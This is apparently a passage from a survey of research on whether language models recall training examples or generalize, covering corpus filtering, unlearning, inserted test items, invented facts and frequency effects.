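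### "A beautiful five days"

An experimenter has to find the examples in a real corpus before withholding them, so a rare and distinctive pattern is a good choice. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but can also say "a beautiful five days", with a singular article before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this pattern in BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus meant to contain about as much language as a person might realistically encounter. They found 2,448 examples among 11.5 million utterances, removed them, and repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size.

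The test had 2,027 sentences that contained the pattern and did not occur in the corpus. The researchers made four damaged versions of each one. For example, "a beautiful five days" would become "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model was correct only if it scored the intact phrase above all four damaged versions, after a correction for how common the individual words are.

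Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the pattern scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats each comparison as an independent coin flip. A fairer baseline is 20%, the rate at which a random ranking of the five phrases would put the right one first, and 47% is still far above that. Simple models that look only at runs of two or four words scored zero.

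The researchers also replaced the pattern with an order that English doesn't allow, "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus scored 37% on the impossible order, which they had seen more than two thousand times, and about 43% on the real pattern, which they had never seen. Something else in the corpus evidently helped them learn the real pattern.

Misra and Mahowald removed other constructions along with the pattern and measured how the models' ratings of it changed. Phrases like "a few days" also put a singular article before a plural noun, and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural amount as one thing. Without such constructions in training, the unseen pattern became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a larger random portion of the corpus lowered its likelihood less. Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" look more like the missing pattern,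 but removing them made no difference.

In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Evening this out had another of the largest effects, lowering ratings of the pattern. The four-word models' ratings dropped as well. Part of the success therefore seems to rest on the heuristic that an adjective is more likely than a number after "a". This heuristic favors "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", but gives no reason to reject "beautiful five days" or "a beautiful days".

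The models trained without the pattern also learned some of its finer restrictions. People dislike "a blue five pencils" because blueness belongs to each pencil and not to the group, and these models also rated such phrases lower. Restoring the half of the examples with more varied wording generally helped more than restoring the half with repetitive wording. Variety would help little if the models had only memorized phrases, because the test phrases were all new.

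So the models did not need a stored example of the pattern. It is still unclear whether they applied an abstract rule about measured amounts or several overlapping heuristics. It is also unclear how close a precedent has to be before using it counts as recall, since "a few days" differs from "a beautiful five days" in only two words.

### The evidence a filter leaves behind

Researchers call such related material *indirect evidence*, meaning text that lacks the pattern but gives a learner information about it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar filtering for many constructions in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy dropped relatively little, and the study concludes that memorization alone cannot explain language models' grammatical abilities. The result supports this conclusion for memorization of direct examples,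 but it doesn't show what the models used instead.

To find which sentences provide indirect evidence about grammar, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small transformers on Wikipedia text. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked every training sentence by an estimate of how much it had helped the models learn that phenomenon. (The estimate does not require retraining, and is discussed again with methods that trace answers to documents.) They set aside the direct examples, then trained new models without the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

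Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen for one phenomenon rarely had much effect on accuracy for another, where the median loss was 0.3 points. The selected sentences shared parts of the phenomenon's grammatical structure much more often than random ones did, but their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences.

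For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This is less surprising given that Dai and colleagues chose the top-ranked indirect sentences but picked the direct ones at random. The direct examples also stayed in the corpus when the indirect evidence was removed. The experiment therefore shows that indirect sentences matter in ordinary training, but it gives only weak evidence about what a model relies on when the direct examples are gone.

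Models sometimes fail to use indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues added sentences with invented words to the training data. Models learned from sentences that showed directly how a word behaves, such as those with the word right before "loves herself". They failed when the only evidence was a longer sentence with other words in between. The outcome might differ for "a beautiful five days" because the corpus contains tens of thousands of related phrases, while an invented word appears only in the sentences written for the experiment.

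Sindlinger and colleagues also state that a filter can isolate an ability only if the ability depends on examples that someone can identify. If a model assembles the ability from many kinds of text, no filter isolates it fully. An experimenter could keep removing related patterns until the model failed, but by then much of the English in the training data would be gone, and the failure would be hard to attribute to any one cause.

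### Chess without checks

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) set out to measure how much the rest of the training data makes up for what is missing. Many of their experiments use chess games, written as sequences of moves. In about 7% of positions, the player's king is under attack, or in check, and the player must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack.

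In their main experiments, Marosi and Antal keep the replies to check in the text, but the training software does not score the model's predictions of them. The model still uses these moves to predict what comes later, but training never adjusts its parameters to make such a reply more probable. The researchers call these models never-supervised and compare them with fully trained models that predict the rest of the data equally well, so that a gap between the two doesn't simply reflect different amounts of general progress.

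A never-supervised model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, while the fully trained model put 2% there. The never-supervised model had clearly not learned that a check forces a response. Among the legal replies, however, its highest-probability move matched the player's 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for a random choice.

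Because the replies were still in the model's input, it might have learned from them indirectly. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, only about three percentage points below fully trained models.

That could reflect only an ability to recognize good moves, so they added a harder test. They paired positions and compared the same two quiet moves on both boards, where one move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move on both, and one that chose at random would do so in 25% of pairs. The smallest model did so in 65% of pairs and the largest, with 163 million parameters, in 78%. Fully trained models reached 93 to 97%.

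These models cannot have recalled a reply to check, since their training data had none. But they could still learn something related from that data, because even in a game without checks, a player may not move a piece that is shielding the king from attack. When Marosi and Antal also stopped scoring predictions in such positions, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%, compared with 19% and 33% when they left out randomly chosen kinds of position.

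One small experiment suggests that the models had no general procedure for escaping check. The researchers took a model whose training data had contained no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block because knights jump over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of this kind. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Training on ordinary moves also lowered it, while training on blocks raised it to 89%. The model seems to have learned separate heuristics for separate kinds of reply, although each result comes from a single run.

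### Failing without being ignorant

Marosi and Antal found a more extreme result with molecules. They used SMILES, a notation in which a molecule is a line of text and a pair of matching digits marks the two ends of a ring. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. They trained a model on such strings without scoring its predictions of the closing digits. Where a ring should have closed, the model wrote another atom and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004.

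The failing model had evidently learned most of what closing rings requires but lacked the last step that turns it into an answer, so a tester would wrongly conclude that it knew nothing about the skill. When the researchers started scoring those digits again, the probability reached 0.36 after two updates. A new network of the same size needed 11.3 million tokens to reach 0.6.

The chess models also caught up quickly. Starting from the most advanced version of each never-supervised model, they needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new network needed to reach the same level, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting some preparatory training that contained no replies to checks. Because a trained network might learn any rule faster than a new one, the researchers also tested a control rule, made by scrambling which moves counted as the right replies. New networks learned the scrambled rule about as easily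 as the real one, but the never-supervised models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for it as for the real one, so most of their head start was specific to real chess.

An experiment with capital cities complicates this interpretation. In training models with 7 billion parameters, Marosi and Antal stopped scoring predictions of a capital's name when it appeared within 128 tokens after its country's name. When they restored the scoring late in training, two models learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a normally trained model had needed. One of them took 12 times as long to learn a scrambled list of capitals as the true list. No procedure can derive that Paris is the capital of France, so the models must have learned the true list faster because of associations they had picked up elsewhere in the text. Quick relearning therefore shows that a model had already learned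 something relevant, but not whether it was part of a skill or part of a fact.

### Why unlearning is no substitute

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so it would be convenient to make a finished model lose a skill and then treat it as if it had never seen the examples. Marosi and Antal tried this in chess in several ways. They trained some models further without scoring moves made in reply to a check, adjusted the parameters of others to make correct replies less probable, and disrupted the internal state of still others whenever the king was in check.

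All the models were then trained on the replies. Starting from the same probability of a legal move, the never-supervised models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill. When only a tenth of the replies were restored, never-supervised models reached the target level in 5 of 13 cases. Models that had lost the skill reached it in 51 of 52, though half of these were already at that level at the start.

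The two groups of models differed most clearly when training resumed without scoring replies to check. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to legal replies with the probability it gave to moves that left the king in danger. In the models whose parameters they had pushed away from correct replies, the legal share rose back to between 81% and 91% within 12 updates, which showed that these models had kept most of the skill but stopped showing it. In models never trained on replies to check, the share changed by less than three percentage points.

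Whether it passes or fails a test, an unlearned model is therefore not a substitute for a model that never saw the examples. The size of the difference varies. The ratio was 4 to 11 for closing rings in molecules and 0.8 to 2.7 for subject-verb agreement in web text, though in the web text case the researchers never managed to reduce the skill to the level of a model that had not learned it.

### How much does a leak matter?

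Even a filter that removes nearly every example may leave enough for a model to learn from. Misra and Mahowald checked 18 examples by hand and found that their search had caught all but one, which was probably a typing error. To test whether missed examples could explain their result, they added 300 phrases with an impossible word order to the corpus, and the models did not learn that order. This suggests that missed examples don't explain the result, but models might learn more from a few stray examples of a real pattern, because the rest of the language supports them.

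The chess experiments allow an estimate. Let f be the share of replies to check that training still scores, and let the odds be the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of one that leaves the king in danger. Marosi and Antal propose that

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to the fully trained model and odds(0) to the never-supervised one. This assumes that the model's prediction is a weighted average of what the skill's own examples teach and what everything else teaches. In chess, the formula matched models that kept as little as 1% of the replies quite closely. Most other skills needed an extra adjustment.

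In the chess models that had progressed furthest, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1). By the formula, a filter that misses one example in fifty then more than doubles the odds of a legal reply. A small leak distorts the comparison more as the fully trained model improves, because each missed example adds more to the odds relative to what the rest of the data contributes. Leaks also have a lasting effect. Small chess models that had kept 3% of the replies later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had kept none.

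### A model from before computers

Training only on text written before a technology existed is a simpler way to exclude it than searching for examples to remove. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Sharma and Chopra could not tell how much Brainfuck was in their models' training data, but there is little doubt that talkie's contains no Python, which appeared sixty years after the cutoff.

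Levine and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The models trained on old text solved a few problems, and every correct solution was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the decoding function. The model copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the prompt already contained the rest of the answer, and a model that copies with occasional changes could make the right change by chance in 100 attempts.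 Success on a function whose inverse requires several coordinated changes would be better evidence.

They had also withheld Python only from the training data and then supplied some in the prompt. The solutions are therefore better evidence of what the model can do with examples in its prompt than of what it can learn about programming from old books. Chan and colleagues' results also suggest that a model that learns from its prompt by resemblance would make small edits to a nearby example.

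For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a *modern twin* on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin does better on most standard tests, though the two models are similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, about half the gap disappears when the researchers drop questions that would make no sense in 1930.

Missing knowledge may not explain all of the remaining gap, because the two sets of text also differ in quality. The old text comes from scanned pages, and conventional software makes many errors when it turns scans into text. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin is therefore not strictly a matched model, since its training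 text is cleaner as well as newer and covers a different mix of subjects.

The models' small size is a further difficulty. Judging by the published chart, even the modern models solved only about a quarter of the Python exercises at best, with 100 attempts at each. Since models that have seen the web do so poorly, the failures of the older-text models are weak evidence of what the missing examples would have contributed. The older-text models' scores were rising slowly with scale, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, so a much larger test is possible.

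### Roosevelt and relativity

Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", but their own model, talkie, names Franklin D. Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and lists laws from the New Deal, his program of economic reforms. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text gets in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when a later edition of an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The researchers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but missed some.

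The chat version was exposed to more modern influence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during training and its last round of training used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shapes its behavior in anachronistic ways.

How much a leak matters depends on what is being tested. A modern preface to a Victorian novel is unlikely to contain Python, so it probably doesn't affect the coding results, but it could easily ruin a test of whether the model can predict the events of the 1930s.

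Discoveries in physics are an especially attractive and vulnerable target for these models. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. GPT-1900 and its successor GPT-1905 are smaller models with even earlier cutoffs. Their developer, mhla, reports in *GPT-1905* that the later model has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity. The description includes no results on physics problems, so it is not evidence for or against rediscovery.

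If such a model did produce a piece of relativity, the experimenter would first have to check that no modern footnote had slipped into the training data, since a single sentence about Einstein could give the idea away. Even with a clean corpus, the model might be following earlier work closely. mhla reports that GPT-1905 has learned about Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, and Lorentz had already written down much of the mathematics that special relativity uses. A correct equation might therefore be close to one of Lorentz's, and the experimenter could tell whether the model had gone further only from the argument around it.

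## Inserting known text and invented facts

Putting text into a corpus is easier than removing every trace of a subject from it. An experimenter who writes an item and inserts it knows what it says and how many times the model trained on it. The experimenter can then measure how much the item contributed by comparing the model with a matched one trained without it.

### With the item and without it

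Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score for any document in a training set. They train many models on random subsets S of the full set D. If A(S) is the model trained on S, and M(A(S), x) is how well that model does on document x, the *counterfactual memorization* of x is

mem(x) = (average of M(A(S), x) over subsets with x) − (average of M(A(S), x) over subsets without x)

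Suppose x is an exam question. If the models that trained on it answer correctly 90% of the time and the others do so 85% of the time, the score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Models can usually answer the question without training on it, which suggests a general ability. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the score is 0.80, and the models that succeed have probably stored the answer.

A low score can be misleading because a model that never saw x may have seen a close copy of it. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a random quarter of the documents. If x has ten near-copies, the chance that a model trained without x also missed all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The other 94% of the comparison models saw at least one copy and can recall the text too, so the score stays near zero. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-copy, scores fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation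 of −0.39.

They wanted this behavior because they aimed to separate rare details from common phrases and public knowledge. Their example of what the score leaves out is that Paris is a city in France, but a model that knows this is still recalling it. A low score therefore means only that the model did not need this particular document.

A high score is ambiguous too, because exposure in training can teach a method as well as an answer. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) correctly attributes a large difference to explicit exposure, but that doesn't settle which of the two a model learned. If only one document in a corpus explained how to add in base 9, models trained on that document would do much better on its examples than models trained without it, perhaps because they had learned the method. The experimenter would have to test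 them on other base-9 sums to find out.

The score also takes a lot of computation. Training involves so much randomness that we learn almost nothing about a document by comparing two models whose training data differ only in that document, and each document would need its own pair. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document in a collection with the same 400 models. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly from the preceding text. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a news report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and boilerplate about stock options 0.04.

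These models had only 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, many more than is usual for a large model. The scores show which kinds of text are easiest to memorize, but not how much a model like K2-Horizon has memorized.

### Eight models and thousands of inserts

Zhang and colleagues averaged over models, but training 400 copies of a large model is too expensive. An experimenter who inserts enough items into the training data can average over those items instead. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The *standard* version was ordinary web text. The *perturbed* version also contained passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, chat logs and benchmark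 questions.

The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserts, so that the counts would be accurate. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

Because the assignment was random, questions inserted 16 times differ only by chance from questions left out. The gap in one model's performance between the two groups therefore estimates the average effect of inserting 16 copies. It does not show which individual answers the model recalled.

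The table shows how well a model's average probability for a question's tokens separates inserted MMLU questions from those left out. A value of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means every inserted question has a higher average probability than every question left out. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the perturbed data | 1B, perturbed | 8B, perturbed | 8B, standard |
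|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| 16 | 0.575 | 0.857 | 0.512 |
| 64 | 0.748 | 1.0 | 0.459 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.476 |

The standard model never saw the questions, so it stays near 0.5. The larger model needed far fewer copies than the smaller one. A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks, at least in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

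Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on an item's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. But a larger corpus also puts more text between the copies and after the last one, so forgetting may account for some of the difference.

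Models do forget text they saw earlier in training. In six more 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers inserted the items during only part of training. A model that saw all the copies in the first quarter showed no memorization of them by the end, while one that saw them all in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them spread evenly throughout. So finding a test question in a corpus does not prove that the finished model can recall it.

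The comparisons between groups of items within one model are the most reliable of these results, because they average over hundreds or thousands of items. The comparisons between models are based on one training run per condition, although the pattern is similar across many tasks. Repeating every run with new random seeds would have taken a lot of computing. The project used about 200,000 A100 GPU hours, and a single 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620 even with the smaller corpus.

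### Did seeing test questions help with others?

The questions inserted zero times can also be used to test whether the perturbed models learned how to answer that kind of question, beyond recalling the ones they were trained on. If they had, they should have beaten the standard models on the questions left out, but mostly they did not. Wei and colleagues found small gains on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and in some settings of HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. On WinoGrande, the perturbed models did worse.

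WinoGrande questions come in pairs with nearly the same wording but different answers. An invented pair might be "Anna lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had a spare" and "Anna lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had forgotten hers". The answer is Anna in the first and Beth in the second. The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair. The perturbed models were less accurate on the other sentence than on questions unrelated to anything they had seen. We would expect this from a model that retrieves a close precedent, because the answer to the stored sentence is wrong for the other one.

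The memorized answers were also tied to their format. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, inserting more copies lowered accuracy. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than chance on the originals. The MMLU result is limited evidence, because the standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can barely handle the format may score at chance even if it learned something from the paraphrases.

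Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out the words a sentence leaves unsaid, was unusable for studying dilution. Many ELLie questions share the same first sentence, and random assignment had put some of them in the training data and held others out, so the two groups were not independent. The perturbed models scored above 50% even on the held-out questions, while the standard models scored near zero, which had seemed to show strong generalization. The researchers' automatic search for duplicates had missed the overlap because the second sentences differed.

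These results seem to conflict with the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on other MuSR questions, but the studies differ in two ways that could matter. Spiesberger and colleagues trained an already capable model further, while the Hubble models were much weaker and had the questions scattered through their pretraining data. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test questions during pretraining is too few to teach a task.

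### Half a million practice problems

A small model did learn from a larger and more varied set of examples. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments during the training of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. They compared it with a model that had the same initial parameters and was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the changes.

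In one of the ten experiments, they replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 computer-generated word problems and their worked solutions. A typical problem defines the number of owls in one place in terms of the number in another, in a chain of up to ten steps. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so there are 23 possible answers and guessing succeeds 4.3% of the time. None of the test problems or their solutions appeared in the training problems. Each prompt included three solved examples.

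| Steps needed | With practice problems (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 40.4 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

Recall of whole solutions cannot explain the results in the first column, because the model had never seen those solutions. It must have learned something that works on new problems of up to ten steps, although far from reliably.

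The rows for 11 and 12 steps are the most interesting because no training problem was that long. Bordt and Pawelczyk report a small but statistically significant ability to solve these longer problems. With about 8,000 test problems per row, the 7.2% accuracy at 11 steps is clearly above chance. But if the model guessed at random whenever it failed, it solved only about 3% of the 11-step problems without guessing. Accuracy also declines smoothly from 9 steps to 12, with no sudden drop beyond the longest training problems, as it would if the model followed a procedure with unreliable steps. However, accuracy at 10 steps was already so low that a sudden drop would have been hard to see.

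The researchers reject the idea that the model used shortcuts, citing an 11-step problem that it solved with no unnecessary steps. This solution shows that the model can sometimes follow the right chain, but not that it did so in its other successes, some of which must be lucky guesses.

Running ten experiments at once saves a lot of money, since the main run took 15 days on eight processors, but one experiment could change the result of another. To check for this before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and trained it for a few more steps with data from one experiment at a time, making up about 1% of the total. After each round, they measured the outcomes of the other experiments, and none changed significantly. The method can detect interference between ordinary benchmarks, since training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy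 on its harder companion ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. However, a few steps of training might not reveal interactions that build up slowly, and the method was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, on word-for-word completion.

In that experiment, the researchers removed 1,000 passages from the training data, and a model trained on the rest still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Near-copies may have remained in the data, or some passages may have been easy to predict. Exact reproduction, a common sign of recall, therefore doesn't prove on its own that a text was in the training data.

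### Pressing a model to memorize

Zhang and Emami press a model to memorize by mixing a sharpened version of the usual training penalty into the training objective, with weight α:

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened

The sharpened penalty divides the network's raw scores for the tokens by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. Suppose only two tokens have any significant probability and the network gives the correct one 45%. Sharpening lowers that to 12% and raises the penalty, −log p, from 0.80 to 2.13. If the network gives the correct token 55% instead, sharpening raises that to 88% and lowers the penalty from 0.60 to 0.13. The sharpened penalty therefore comes mostly from tokens of the training text that the network does not yet rank first.

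For each of five benchmarks, Zhang and Emami inserted 50 questions with their answers and held out 950. They trained each of six models at several values of α, with three random seeds. As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy on the inserted questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.03 (one or two questions) and 0.38 (about 19 questions). Accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For example, the smallest model went from 43.6% to 43.1% on ARC-Easy.

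Even with α = 0, the method is ordinary training, which already causes some memorization, so it cannot produce a model that memorizes nothing. The sharpened penalty also applies to the whole training text rather than specifically to stored answers.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Zhang and Emami also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Memorizing the seen questions should widen the perplexity gap between unseen and seen questions, because the model would predict the seen ones relatively better. The gap instead shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α increased, yet they treat this as a sign of stronger memorization. They also report that larger models respond more strongly, but two of the sizes they list for Meta's OPT models do not match any version that Meta released.

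### Facts that nobody could work out

Training a model on an invented fact removes the doubt about whether it recalled an answer or computed it. If a model is trained on a text in which Dora Sloan, an invented person, was born in Phoenix, and it then gives Phoenix as her birthplace, it is either recalling the text or making a lucky guess. Because repeating the fact is recall by design, it is more useful to test what else the model can do with the fact.

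The least demanding test is to rephrase the question. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their Hubble models on paraphrased biographies of people like Dora Sloan. Given all but one of a person's details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked the missing detail from a list 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. But when the prompt contained only the name, the paraphrase-trained model did better for people whose biographies appeared many times in its training data. Varied wording seems to help a model store a fact separately from any particular sentence.

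Even this kind of storage takes a lot of text. In another of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk used four texts about invented entities, each in thousands of paraphrases. Every 1,000 training steps, software measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to questions about these entities, then inserted more or fewer paraphrases to keep that probability rising on schedule. By the end, the inserted paraphrases totaled 26 million tokens, an average of 6.5 million per text, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. An ordinary document that appears once in the training data probably leaves a much weaker trace.

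Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated a fact from its wording more completely. They trained finished models on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes through 100 such pairs for each of five relations, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could complete them. One more pass through 50 of the pairs per relation, this time with an ordinary phrasing such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", raised its average accuracy across differently worded questions from 0.36 to 0.76. It also improved on the other 50 pairs, so it had learned what [X] meant and applied that to pairs it had stored earlier.

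For authorship, one pair and one phrasing were enough to reach 0.75 on new phrasings. The model generalized across ways of asking the question, but it still recalls the answers, since no rule leads from Gene Finley to Cody Ross.

### Consequences that the text never stated

A person who knows that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother can immediately say that Gene Finley is Cody Ross's child. Language models often cannot make this kind of inference, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse* in 2023. One likely reason is that training on "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" teaches the network to predict the second name from the first, but not the reverse.

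Wu and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way on the forward facts had an accuracy of 0.01 on reversed questions. Their own method had the model memorize the forward facts, then trained it on reversed versions of some of them. Its accuracy on the remaining reversals for the "mother" relation rose from 0 to 0.26. When the original fact appeared in the prompt, the model answered every reversed question correctly.

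They also tested whether a model could combine two stored facts. The model learned that one invented person was the mother of another, and that the second person had studied at a certain university. The mother and the university never appeared in the same training text. They then asked the model where the mother's child had studied.

| Passes through the first set of facts before the second was added | Accuracy when writing the answer | Accuracy when choosing from 100 options |
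|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

With both facts in the prompt, accuracy was 0.95. Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorization helps reasoning. The table supports this only weakly, because the score for written answers does not improve until the last row, where it jumps to 0.36 while the multiple-choice score stays the same. A few repeated runs would show whether that jump is real.

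Comparing this result with the model's score when the facts are in its prompt is more informative. A model that is right 95 to 100% of the time in that case has a method for reversing and combining facts. It can also repeat the facts it was trained on, so it fails because the method does not work well on facts stored in its parameters. A low score on unstated consequences is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a procedure. Training on the task itself may also help, since the small networks that Du and colleagues trained on thousands of two-step questions about invented people learned to answer new ones.

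Models learned all of these facts in further training, after pretraining was finished. Hubble includes a rough test of whether models can infer unstated consequences of text inserted during pretraining. The inserted chats came from people playing assigned characters, such as a blonde dancer who dislikes country music. In each chat, the researchers renamed the first speaker "chatbot" and gave the second a random username. The second speaker's character description was never in the data. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as chance. Given a description and ten usernames, they did better, choosing correctly at best 34% of the time, for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. So the models could make some use of what they had stored, but perhaps only by matching words, since a chat about dancing and a description of a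 dancer share vocabulary.

### False facts in thousands of documents

A false fact is harder to plant than an invented one because the rest of the corpus contradicts it. No other text conflicts with a made-up biography, but a claim that Paris is in Spain has to outweigh all the training text about France. If the model rejects the claim or draws no consequences from it, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the model failed to learn it or learned it but was influenced more by the contradicting text.

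Experimenters therefore use a lot of text. In *synthetic document finetuning*, one model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and another model trains on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 such models, each trained for one pass over 10,000 documents about its own fact, with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. The model that took its facts from the prompt abandoned them more easily when someone argued with it over several turns.

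A model that maintains a belief against counterarguments holds it firmly, but may not have inferred anything from it. A correct answer about a consequence of the belief does not show inference either if the documents mentioned that consequence. Suppose the false fact is that a town's only bridge collapsed last year. Articles written on that assumption will mention detours and crowded ferries, so a model asked how people now cross the river may be recalling an article. To test for inference, the experimenter must choose a consequence in advance and keep it out of all 10,000 documents. This poses the same difficulty as filtering a corpus, but on a much smaller scale.

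Documents written by a model may also be too artificial to stand in for ordinary training text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model, before training on such documents, rated those on most subjects as very likely to be machine-generated, often nearly as likely as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Models can evidently learn from text they rate as synthetic, but they may learn from it differently than from a genuine newspaper.

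Facts planted in finished models also call for caution because they are added after all other training. They resemble text inserted in the last quarter of a Hubble run, which left the strongest trace. A fact that a model met once early in pretraining has had far longer to fade, and later documents may have restated or contradicted it. A fairer test would plant facts throughout pretraining, keep chosen consequences of those facts out of the corpus, and train a matched model without the facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach could make this practical by sharing one training run among many such tests, provided that the planted facts are unrelated.

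## Tracing an answer to its training documents

Planting a fact or a test question requires training a model on it. Other methods leave the training data unchanged and estimate how changing it would have affected the model. The simplest method counts how often the parts of a question occur in the data. A more ambitious one gives each document an *influence score*, which estimates how the model's output would change if that document had slightly more or less weight in training.

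### Common numbers and correct answers

GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 432 when asked for 24 × 18, but for 23 × 18 it answered 462 instead of 414. The number 24 is more common than 23 in the model's training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested the model on both numbers multiplied by every whole number from 0 to 99 and found it more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24.

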